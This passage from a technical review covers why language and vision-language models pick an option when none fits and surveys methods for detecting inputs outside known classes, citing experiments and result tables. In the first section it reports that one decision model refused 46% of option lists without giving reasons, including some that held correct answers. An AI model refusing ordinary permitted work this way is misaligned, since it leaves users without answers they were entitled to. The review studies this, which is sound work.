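The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because in both the model has to say which passage helps answer a question. The rate fell by 12 to 21 percentage points when the passages came from the question's own list of unhelpful ones. The legal test has a harder list of choices, but it is also a different task. The model reads the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and has to say which of ten articles was violated, when the official answer is none. Similar-looking choices therefore can't account for the whole fall to 7–37%.

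Without a "none" option, the models gave their top choice an average probability of between 0.49 and 0.87 on lists with no correct choice, so a high probability didn't guarantee that the list contained one. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer on 46% of the lists of unrelated choices and gave no reasons. In one case that Munot followed up, it answered once he added "none of the above" or a passage that fitted, which suggests that a list with no fitting choice can trigger a refusal. But it also refused some lists that contained correct choices, so a refusal doesn't reliably indicate that no choice fits.

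### New intents and unusual texts

Software that sorts customer messages has this problem when customers ask for things its developers never listed. In *Prompting for the Unknown*, Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) compared four language models with three older classifiers that also learn from a few examples per class. They tested them on three collections of customer messages and treated up to 60% of the classes as unknown. Each language model saw the five labelled examples most similar to the new message and could answer "unknown". The older classifiers rejected messages below a confidence threshold, which the researchers set using other messages with simulated unknown classes.

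Language models and classifiers with a tuned threshold followed similar trends as the share of unknown classes grew, so forced choice is not a special weakness of language models. Among the language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did worst, while Phi-4 and the larger Llama 3.3 were among the best.

The two groups made different mistakes. Grote and colleagues took a majority vote in each group and used the phi coefficient to measure how far the errors coincided. The coefficient is 0 if errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. It was 0.50 for known classes but only 0.14 for unknown ones. One group often correctly classified a message that the other got wrong, so a system that used both might catch more unknown requests, although it could also reject more legitimate ones.

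In *Can LLMs Find a Needle in a Haystack?*, Barrett, Bajaj and Kingan (2025) tested whether language models could find the off-topic texts in a collection when these made up 1–5% of it. In one version, the prompt named both the ordinary topics and the unusual ones. In another, the prompt named no topics, and the model had to return the texts that didn't belong from a sample of 500. The table shows the AUROC for each collection, averaged over the tests. R-NMF and DATE are older methods built for this task.

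| Collection | R-NMF | DATE | GPT-4o, topics named | GPT-4o, no topics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no topics | o1-preview, no topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news (6 tests) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Newsgroup posts (4 tests) | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wikipedia biographies (2 tests) | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The good results came when the prompt told the model what the unusual texts were about, which made the task ordinary classification. When it didn't, the language models mostly did worse than the older methods, and on newsgroup posts they did no better than chance. Barrett and colleagues found that the models responded to features other than topic, such as writing style or the mention of a particular currency. But a text can be unusual in many ways, and the model has to guess which one matters if the prompt doesn't say.

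The scoring also put the language models at some disadvantage. The older methods rank every text, while a language model returns a list. The AUROC of a list is the average of the share of unusual texts it contains and the share of ordinary texts it leaves out. A list with no unusual texts and 2% of the ordinary ones scores (0% + 98%)/2, or 0.49, which was a common result. When 1% of the texts are unusual, a sample of 500 contains only about five, so finding one more raises the AUROC by about 0.1. This may be why o1-preview scored 0.500 on one Reuters test with 1% unusual texts and 0.998 on another. The models date from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

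### Explanations for the forced choice

The simplest explanation is that the prompt implies there is a right answer. On an exam, choosing the least bad option makes sense because one of the options is nearly always correct. Kim and Jung tested this explanation by changing only the instructions. The table gives the share of wrong choices on questions the model had always solved.

| Model | Scoring rule only | Told to abstain if unsure | Told to abstain if no option is correct |
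|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Stating in the prompt that there might be no correct option substantially reduced errors for every model, whereas permission to abstain when unsure had mixed effects. The assumption that one of the options is correct is therefore a cause of the errors, but it can't be the only one, because errors remained after the prompt removed it.

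GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong choices was about 13% whether the penalty for a wrong answer was half a point or 2 points. A right answer earned 4 points, so guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 11% at the smaller penalty and above 33% at the larger one. Either the model gave most of the wrong options it chose more than a one-in-three chance of being right, or it did not take the penalty into account.

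Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, found that wording matters in simpler questions too. They gave models sums with two answer options, both wrong, and told them to reply only with A or B. A reply counted as a success if it pointed out the problem or gave the correct sum. Llama 3.1 405B succeeded 42.5% of the time with the original wording and 80% on average over six wordings. Warning that the right answer might be missing raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from nearly 0% to 99%, but GPT-4o's only from 0% to 0.9%.

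The list of options may also interfere with reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes reasoning models that searched for ways to justify the listed options instead of working through the question. Their answers improved substantially when the options were removed, while the score of a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-8B fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. The experiment supports the idea that options distract a model, but every question had a right answer on the original list, so it did not measure whether models can reject a list when nothing on it fits.

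A second explanation is that models pick a label because their training rewards them for being helpful and following instructions. Góral and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with later versions of the same models. The table gives their success rates on the sums when they received no warning.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Aligned with human preferences |
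|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | – | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | – | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | – | 39% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% | 100% |

Later training made three of the four models much worse, but DeepSeekMath recovered completely after its final stage. Training can therefore both produce and remove the forced choice. On exam questions, however, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B did worse than the later one.

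The scoring probably exaggerates the advantage of base models. A base model that ignores "reply only with A or B" and writes the sum counts as a success, whether or not it detected that both options are wrong. A model that follows the instruction can't succeed, since neither letter is right. But even when the options for a sum were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku followed the instruction and chose one every time, whereas Llama 3.1 405B and the base version of Qwen2-Math always refused.

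Góral and colleagues also found a similar tendency in people. They suggest that human raters pass it on to models through the feedback used in training, but their experiments didn't trace any model's behaviour back to its raters.

A third explanation is that rejecting a list takes more work than choosing from it. A model can choose by finding the option that looks best, without determining whether it is true, but it has to rule out every option to answer "none". As with separate density tests for each class, a longer list gives more chances for a mistake. If a model had an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting each option, it would accept at least one of three options 6% of the time, and at least one of 76 banking categories 78% of the time.

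*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) argues for the comparative part of this account. Even when given examples in which "none of the above" was the right answer, every model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose it at most 48.5% of the time when it was correct. Differences between subjects also fit this account. Tam and colleagues report two sets of figures for the fall in accuracy, and in both the fall is far smaller for mathematics (15% or 18%) than for business ethics (48% or 66%). In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer and find that it isn't listed, so it doesn't have to weigh each option.

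There is less evidence that the number of options is a cause. Góral and colleagues varied it in medical questions and found that models did badly however many options there were. Having models judge options one at a time isn't an easy fix either. When Munot replaced lists that had several correct choices with a yes-or-no question about each choice, the decision models identified the exact set of correct choices less often in eight of nine comparisons. They seem better at comparing choices than at judging whether one is good enough, though nobody has yet run the same comparison on lists with no correct choice.

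The last explanation concerns the option's wording. *None of the Others* conjectures that models learned from their training text that options like "None of the above" are rarely right. Tam and colleagues tested different wordings of the correct option. Llama 3 8B chose it 32% of the time when it read "None of the above" and 13% of the time when it read "Answer not found". GPT-4o mini chose it 48% and 38% of the time. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so part of the result depends on the exact wording, as in the umbrella example.

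Models can also be biased towards "none". Llama 3 chose "none-of-them" for 38.9% of the EquInfer questions without a right answer, and found the right equation for 30.3% of those that had one. When the researchers replaced a wrong equation with "none-of-them", its accuracy on questions with a right equation fell to 15.3%. On this task, Llama 3 favoured the phrase whether or not it was correct. Fine-tuning can cause a milder shift towards "none". When Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with this option, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where "none" was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong.

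## Getting language and vision-language models to answer none

### Prompts that allow a rejection

The simplest remedy is to list "unknown" among the options and warn the model that it may be the right answer. Without the warning, small models can fail to reject anything. In *Few-Shot Open-Set Classification via Reasoning-Aware Decomposition*, Singh and Yannakoudakis (2025) had Llama 3.2 3B reason step by step before sorting texts into a few known classes. They scored it by F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found and is 1 for a perfect result. On a collection of customer requests, F1 for those that fit no class was 0.21 when the prompt hinted that such requests might appear, and zero without the hint. On two other tasks, the hint raised this score from 0.11 to 0.29 and from 0.09 to 0.36. F1 for the known classes changed by at most 0.03, so the hint caused the model to wrongly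 reject few texts that belonged to them.

Other models answer "none" too often once they have the option. LLaVA-v1.6, a small vision-language model, answered "none of these classes" for most photographs from 200 known classes, so it classified only 2.45% of them correctly.

A developer can also ask about each label separately ("Is this a refund request?") and return "none" if every answer is no, so the model doesn't have to choose between labels. But a list of 77 banking categories then takes 77 requests per message. To keep the whole list from accepting more than 5% of messages that fit no category, each question could wrongly accept only about one in 1,500 of them, assuming the questions' errors are independent. Questions that strict would probably also reject many messages that do fit a category.

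It takes less computation to ask two questions, first whether any listed class fits and then which one. *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification* (2025) describes items in a network as text, then uses language-model prompts for a first step of this kind. However, if the model wrongly rejects an item at the first question, the second can't correct the mistake.

### Letting the model suggest other labels

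In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2025) ask a vision-language model to rate, in a single reply, its confidence from 0 to 100 in each of 200 ImageNet classes and in "none of these classes". The ratings needn't add up to 100, so the model can rate every known class low. The prompt tells it to choose "none" if no class fits, if it is unsure, or if it would need another class. Models copied a single sample reply whatever the image showed, so the prompt contains two, one for an image that belongs to a listed class and one for an image that doesn't. The score used to detect images outside the known classes depends on the highest confidence given to any known class, after a softmax over all the ratings.

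GPT-4o reached AUROCs of 0.921 on NINCO and 0.814 on SSB-Hard, two collections of near OOD photographs. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, reached 0.853 and 0.784 on the same collections, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 0.722 and 0.581. GPT-4o scored at least 0.958 on three far OOD collections. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Models often recognised the object and still chose a listed class. InternVL2-26B, an open model, described a spider, its body and its web in detail, then answered "spider web" with a confidence of 99.99, because the list included that but not "spider". Kim and colleagues conclude that vision-language models tend to avoid answers outside the categories in the prompt. They suggest this may come from training on images paired with matching text, or from later training on human preferences, but they didn't test either explanation. However,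 when the prompt listed only the known classes, models often responded to junk by naming the real object or refusing to choose.

Their remedy, ReGuide, first shows the model the image and asks for 20 classes that look similar and 20 that look different. It then adds these 40 names to the 200 known classes and "none of these classes", and repeats the original request. One model had called a picture of a doughnut a bagel. With ReGuide, it answered "chocolate dipped donut", which counted as a rejection because it was one of the suggested classes.

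The next table covers a sample of 4,170 images, of which 400 are members. The last two columns give the share of all junk accepted when the threshold is set to keep 90% or 95% of members.

| Model | Junk given "none" or a suggested class | AUROC, NINCO | AUROC, SSB-Hard | Junk accepted at 90% | Junk accepted at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 26.9% | 0.583 | 0.525 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
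| InternVL2-26B with ReGuide | 89.1% | 0.865 | 0.904 | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| InternVL2-76B | 55.5% | 0.719 | 0.620 | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| InternVL2-76B with ReGuide | 91.1% | 0.914 | 0.877 | 8.9% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 0.940 | 0.823 | 15.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o with ReGuide | 96.0% | 0.968 | 0.926 | 4.0% | 25.7% |

Near OOD detection improved most. GPT-4o's AUROC on far OOD images was already above 0.95 and rose or fell by about 0.01 or less. The suggested classes have to come from the image. When GPT-4o suggested extra classes from only the names of the known classes, InternVL2-26B's AUROC on all junk rose from 0.631 to just 0.659, compared with 0.932 for ReGuide, which bases its suggestions on the image.

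ReGuide made the last column worse for the two stronger models. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a small group of members whose official label fits the picture badly or names only one of several objects in it. The models suggested a better name for such pictures and then chose it. A user who needs those pictures sorted into the known classes still loses them, although Kim and colleagues say that this is "not a negative effect of ReGuide". The models could also reject accurately labeled pictures. In the researchers' illustration, the classes suggested for a photograph of an airplane include "airliner" and "turboprop", and a model that chose either of these more specific names would have rejected a picture that belongs to a known class.

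Few members seem to be wrongly rejected overall. Accuracy on members, which counts a rejection as an error, rose slightly in all three models, from 90.6% to 91.6% for GPT-4o. However, these figures cover only replies in the requested format, and the share of GPT-4o's replies in that format fell from 87.6% to 79.6%. A deployed system would also have to handle the remaining fifth.

The 95% column is also unstable, because most of the open models' scores are close to 0 or 100. The softmax may contribute to this, since it turns a ten-point lead on a scale of 0 to 100 into odds of 22,000 to 1. If slightly more than 5% of members get the lowest possible score, a threshold that keeps 95% of them must accept everything. This probably explains why InternVL2-76B without ReGuide accepted 44.5% of junk in this sample and 100% in a larger one, although its AUROC was about the same in both.

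### Training on incomplete lists

Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer "unknown", but the developer needs examples for which that answer is right. In *Beyond the Known*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) take these examples from the known classes. Their method, UnLLM, puts a random subset of the known labels in each training prompt, and the model has to write "unknown" if the right label is missing.

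Suppose a bank has labelled messages for five classes: refund, exchange rate, lost card, close account and change PIN. If each training prompt lists three of these labels, there are ten possible lists, and six include "lost card". The target for "I can't find my card" is therefore "lost card" with those six lists and "unknown" with the other four. Because the target depends on the list, the model can't succeed by memorising one label for the message. After training, the prompt lists all five labels, and the model should answer "unknown" to a question about umbrellas.

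Left-out classes are useful stand-ins for junk because they require no extra data collection and resemble the members in style and subject, as near OOD inputs do. But the model also trains on the left-out classes under their proper names, which it never does with real junk. It could learn to find the best of the five labels, then write that label if it is on the list and "unknown" if it isn't. This rule would make no errors in training if the model classified every message correctly. But with all five labels in the prompt, the model would never answer "unknown", and it would give the umbrella question the closest banking label.

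A fair test therefore needs classes that never appear in training. Chen and colleagues report that UnLLM consistently beat the strongest earlier methods on six open-set benchmarks, so their model must have learned more than this rule. They also adjust the model's internal representations, its raw outputs and how it reaches a decision, which may explain some of the gain.

Training of this kind can also make a model reject too much, as it did when Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none" option. In the example, "unknown" is the target 40% of the time. If junk makes up a much smaller share of real messages, the model's probabilities for "unknown" are too high and need the same correction as a reject class's probabilities.

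### Learning to reject from a few examples

Singh and Yannakoudakis trained Llama 3.2 3B with only 4, 8 or 16 examples per class. They replaced the class names with letters so that the model had to learn from the examples. (With the real names, small models did well even on junk, partly because naming any class outside the list counted as a correct rejection.) Their method, Wasserstein GFN, adapts a generative flow network, which learns to produce each sequence with a probability proportional to a reward. It works in four steps:

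1. The original model writes short descriptions of the input and of the class that the examples suggest.
2. A second version of the model learns to assign the right label after such descriptions. The method subtracts an amount from the reward that grows towards the end of the sequence, which keeps training from settling too early on a few descriptions.
3. For a new input, a program pairs each description with each label and subtracts the second model's log-probability from the original model's, token by token.
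4. It compares these differences with those of known wrong pairings, such as a description of a disease with the label for food. If one class stands out as unlike its wrong pairings, the description counts as a vote for that class, and otherwise as a vote for rejection. The majority wins.

The original model serves as a kind of background model, as in the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues. Like UnLLM, the method uses misplaced members as stand-ins for junk. A class stands out if its z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations, is at least 3.5. An ordinary z-score can't exceed 3 with ten classes, so Singh and Yannakoudakis presumably used a version based on medians, for which 3.5 is a common cutoff.

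The table gives F1 for known classes, then for junk, with eight examples per class. "Reasoning" means step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting) with the hint about junk. The three tasks are, in order, identifying the type of thing a text names, identifying emotions, and sorting customer requests by subject.

| Method | Types of thing (4 classes) | Emotions (4 classes) | Customer requests (10 classes) |
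|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, reasoning | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.47 / 0.21 |
| 3B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.58 / 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.00 |
| 3B, Wasserstein GFN | 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.56 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.30 |
| 70B, reasoning | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the correct label for each example. Since every example belonged to a known class, the fine-tuned model almost never rejected an input. Reasoning was better at identifying junk, meaning inputs that fit no class, but more examples could make it worse at identifying them. With the emotions fear, love and gratitude, its F1 for junk fell from 0.59 with four examples per class to 0.40 with eight and 0.10 with sixteen. Longer lists of examples may bias the model towards assigning every input to one of the classes, though nobody has tested that explanation.

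Wasserstein GFN had the best F1 for junk among the three small-model methods in 20 of 27 set-ups for types of thing and in 26 of 27 for emotions. On customer requests, fine-tuning did better on known classes, so there was a trade-off between rejecting junk and recognizing known classes. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B did better in every column of the results table, but it took at least a minute per input on four graphics processors, while the small model took 5 to 8 seconds on one.

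These experiments show that small models can learn to reject without any junk examples, but not that a developer with meaningful class names needs this method. A bank, for example, would normally call its classes "refund" and "lost card" rather than A and B.

### Comparing an image with unrelated words

CLIP can't write "none" because it matches images with text and doesn't generate text. One network turns the image into a list of numbers h, another turns each label into a list e, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how well they match. The cosine is typically about 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatch. A standard detector called MCM applies the maximum softmax rule to the image's similarities with the known labels, so it too measures only how well the best label matches the image compared with the other labels.

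Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add thousands of other words to the list. Their method, NegLabel, treats the K known labels and M negative labels as one long list. A softmax gives each entry the share exp(cos(h, e)/τ) divided by the sum of this quantity over the whole list. Adding up the shares of the known labels gives the score

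S(x) = Σ_known exp(cos(h, eᵢ)/τ) / [Σ_known exp(cos(h, eᵢ)/τ) + Σ_negative exp(cos(h, ẽⱼ)/τ)]

The temperature τ magnifies the small differences between similarities. A low score suggests that the image belongs to none of the known classes. The score sums over the known labels instead of taking only the highest one, so it stays high when CLIP matches an image about equally well to two similar known classes, such as husky and malamute.

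In a made-up example, the known labels are cat and dog, τ is 0.01, and every photograph has a similarity of 0.10 to "dog" and to each of 10,000 negative labels.

| Photograph | Similarity to "cat" | Share of "cat" among known labels | Score with 10,000 negative labels | Average score over 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.30 | nearly 100% | 0.99998 | nearly 1 |
| Blurred cat | 0.19 | 99.99% | 0.45 | 0.99 |
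| Bus | 0.12 | 88% | 0.0008 | 0.08 |

The bus gets a very low score even though none of the negative labels describes it. But the blurred cat loses more than half its score to thousands of words that each match it badly. To limit this, Jiang and colleagues divide the negative labels into groups, calculate the score with each group separately and average the results. Grouping also helps if a negative label matches a member better than the member's own label does, because the negative label can lower only one group's score. The drawback is that a word that correctly describes a junk input also affects only one group.

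The negative labels come from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large dictionary database. Jiang and colleagues rank these words by their distance from the known labels and keep the 10,000 most distant. They measure a word's distance as the 5th percentile of its distances to the labels, rather than the minimum, so that one odd label can't exclude a useful word. Keeping only distant words makes inputs from the known classes less likely to match a negative label, but it also removes the words closest to near-OOD inputs, which resemble a known class without belonging to one. If "cat" is a known label, "lynx" will probably not make the list.

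Jiang and colleagues justify a long list theoretically by treating each negative label as an independent test that matches a member with probability p₁ and junk with a higher probability p₂. The average difference in matches between junk and members grows in proportion to the number of labels, M, while the random variation grows only with √M. If p₁ is 1% and p₂ is 2%, a threshold that keeps 95% of members accepts about 14% of junk with 1,000 labels and about one in a billion with 10,000. In practice, NegLabel accepted 25.4% of junk with 10,000 labels. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that added labels eventually overlap with earlier ones or stop separating members from junk.

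### Learned negatives and better-chosen words

Other researchers train negative prompts or a text encoder to process them. CLIPN adds "no" to the known labels and trains a second text encoder on extra data to process the negated labels. NegPrompt and LSN use examples of the known classes to learn negative prompts, which are lists of numbers that the text encoder processes like words. *Unknown Text Learning for CLIP-Based Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* optimises universal "unknown" words using only samples from the known classes.

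In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods with their own, InterNeg. The known classes are ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the figures are averages over four collections, which cover plants and animals, scenes, places and textures.

| Method | What it adds | What it requires | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Nothing | Class names | 0.908 | 43.9% |
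| CLIPN | "No" versions of the labels | Training on extra data | 0.931 | 31.1% |
| LSN | Learned negative prompts | Training on members | 0.930 | 30.2% |
| NegLabel | 10,000 distant words | Class names | 0.942 | 25.4% |
| NegPrompt | Learned negative prompts | Training on members | 0.948 | 23.0% |
| InterNeg | 2,000 words, and junk found during use | 16 images per class | 0.974 | 14.0% |

All the FPR95 figures are measured at a threshold that rejects 5% of members, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But setting that threshold requires a sample of members, which a user with only class names doesn't have. The averages also combine very different results. NegLabel accepted 1.9% of the plants and animals but 43.6% of the textures.

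Xu and colleagues start from members that NegLabel wrongly rejects. In one case, a picture of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than its own label. In others, no single word matched better than the right label, but many weak matches together outweighed it, as with the blurred cat. They argue that these errors occur because NegLabel selects words by comparing text with text, but then uses them by comparing images with text, as CLIP learned to do. A word far from every label may still be close to an image.

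InterNeg therefore averages the features of 16 images for each class. It keeps a word only if, for every class, the word is farther from the class's average than the class's label is. From those words, it selects the 2,000 with the largest total margin.

The second part of the method finds new negative labels during use. When an image scores below 0.35, the program treats it as junk and searches for a list of numbers that CLIP's text encoder would match with it. If the list passes the same distance test as the words, the program adds it to the negative labels, up to a maximum of 2,000.

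Selecting better words accounts for little of InterNeg's improvement. That change alone lowered the FPR95 from 25.4% to 24.1%, while combining NegLabel's words with the junk found during use lowered it to 14.8%, close to the full method's 14.0%. Learning during use also carries a risk for members, because if the program mistakes an unusual cat for junk and adds it to the negative labels, similar cats will score lower from then on. The distance test should prevent some of these mistakes, and InterNeg still beat the best earlier method when members outnumbered junk by 1,000 to 1 or junk outnumbered members by 100 to 1.

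Xu and colleagues call InterNeg zero-shot because it does no training on the known classes, but it does use 16 labelled photographs for each of 1,000 classes, or 16,000 in total. With four per class, it still outperformed its closest competitor.

Near OOD remains hard for all these methods. On a benchmark that separates near from far OOD, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 23.7% for far OOD and 69.5% for near OOD. InterNeg lowered these to 17.0% and 65.4%, so a user who wanted to keep 95% of members would still accept about two-thirds of the near OOD images.

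### What access each method needs

Many developers use a language model through a service that accepts a prompt and returns text, which rules out several of these methods.

| Method | Access required |
|---|---|
| "Unknown" option, separate questions, ReGuide | Text replies (and image input for ReGuide) |
| NegLabel | The numerical features of images and words |
| CLIPN, NegPrompt, LSN | The model's weights, for training |
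| InterNeg | The weights, to work backwards from images to text features during use |
| UnLLM | The weights, for fine-tuning |
| Wasserstein GFN | The weights for training, and token probabilities during use |

ReGuide doesn't need access to probabilities because the model writes its confidences as text, but it takes two requests per image. A developer who can't inspect the main model can still run NegLabel on an open model such as OpenCLIP to filter out images that fit none of the classes before sending the rest to the main model. Each stage will wrongly reject some images that do belong to a class. If each keeps 95% of those images and their mistakes are unrelated, about 90% get through both.
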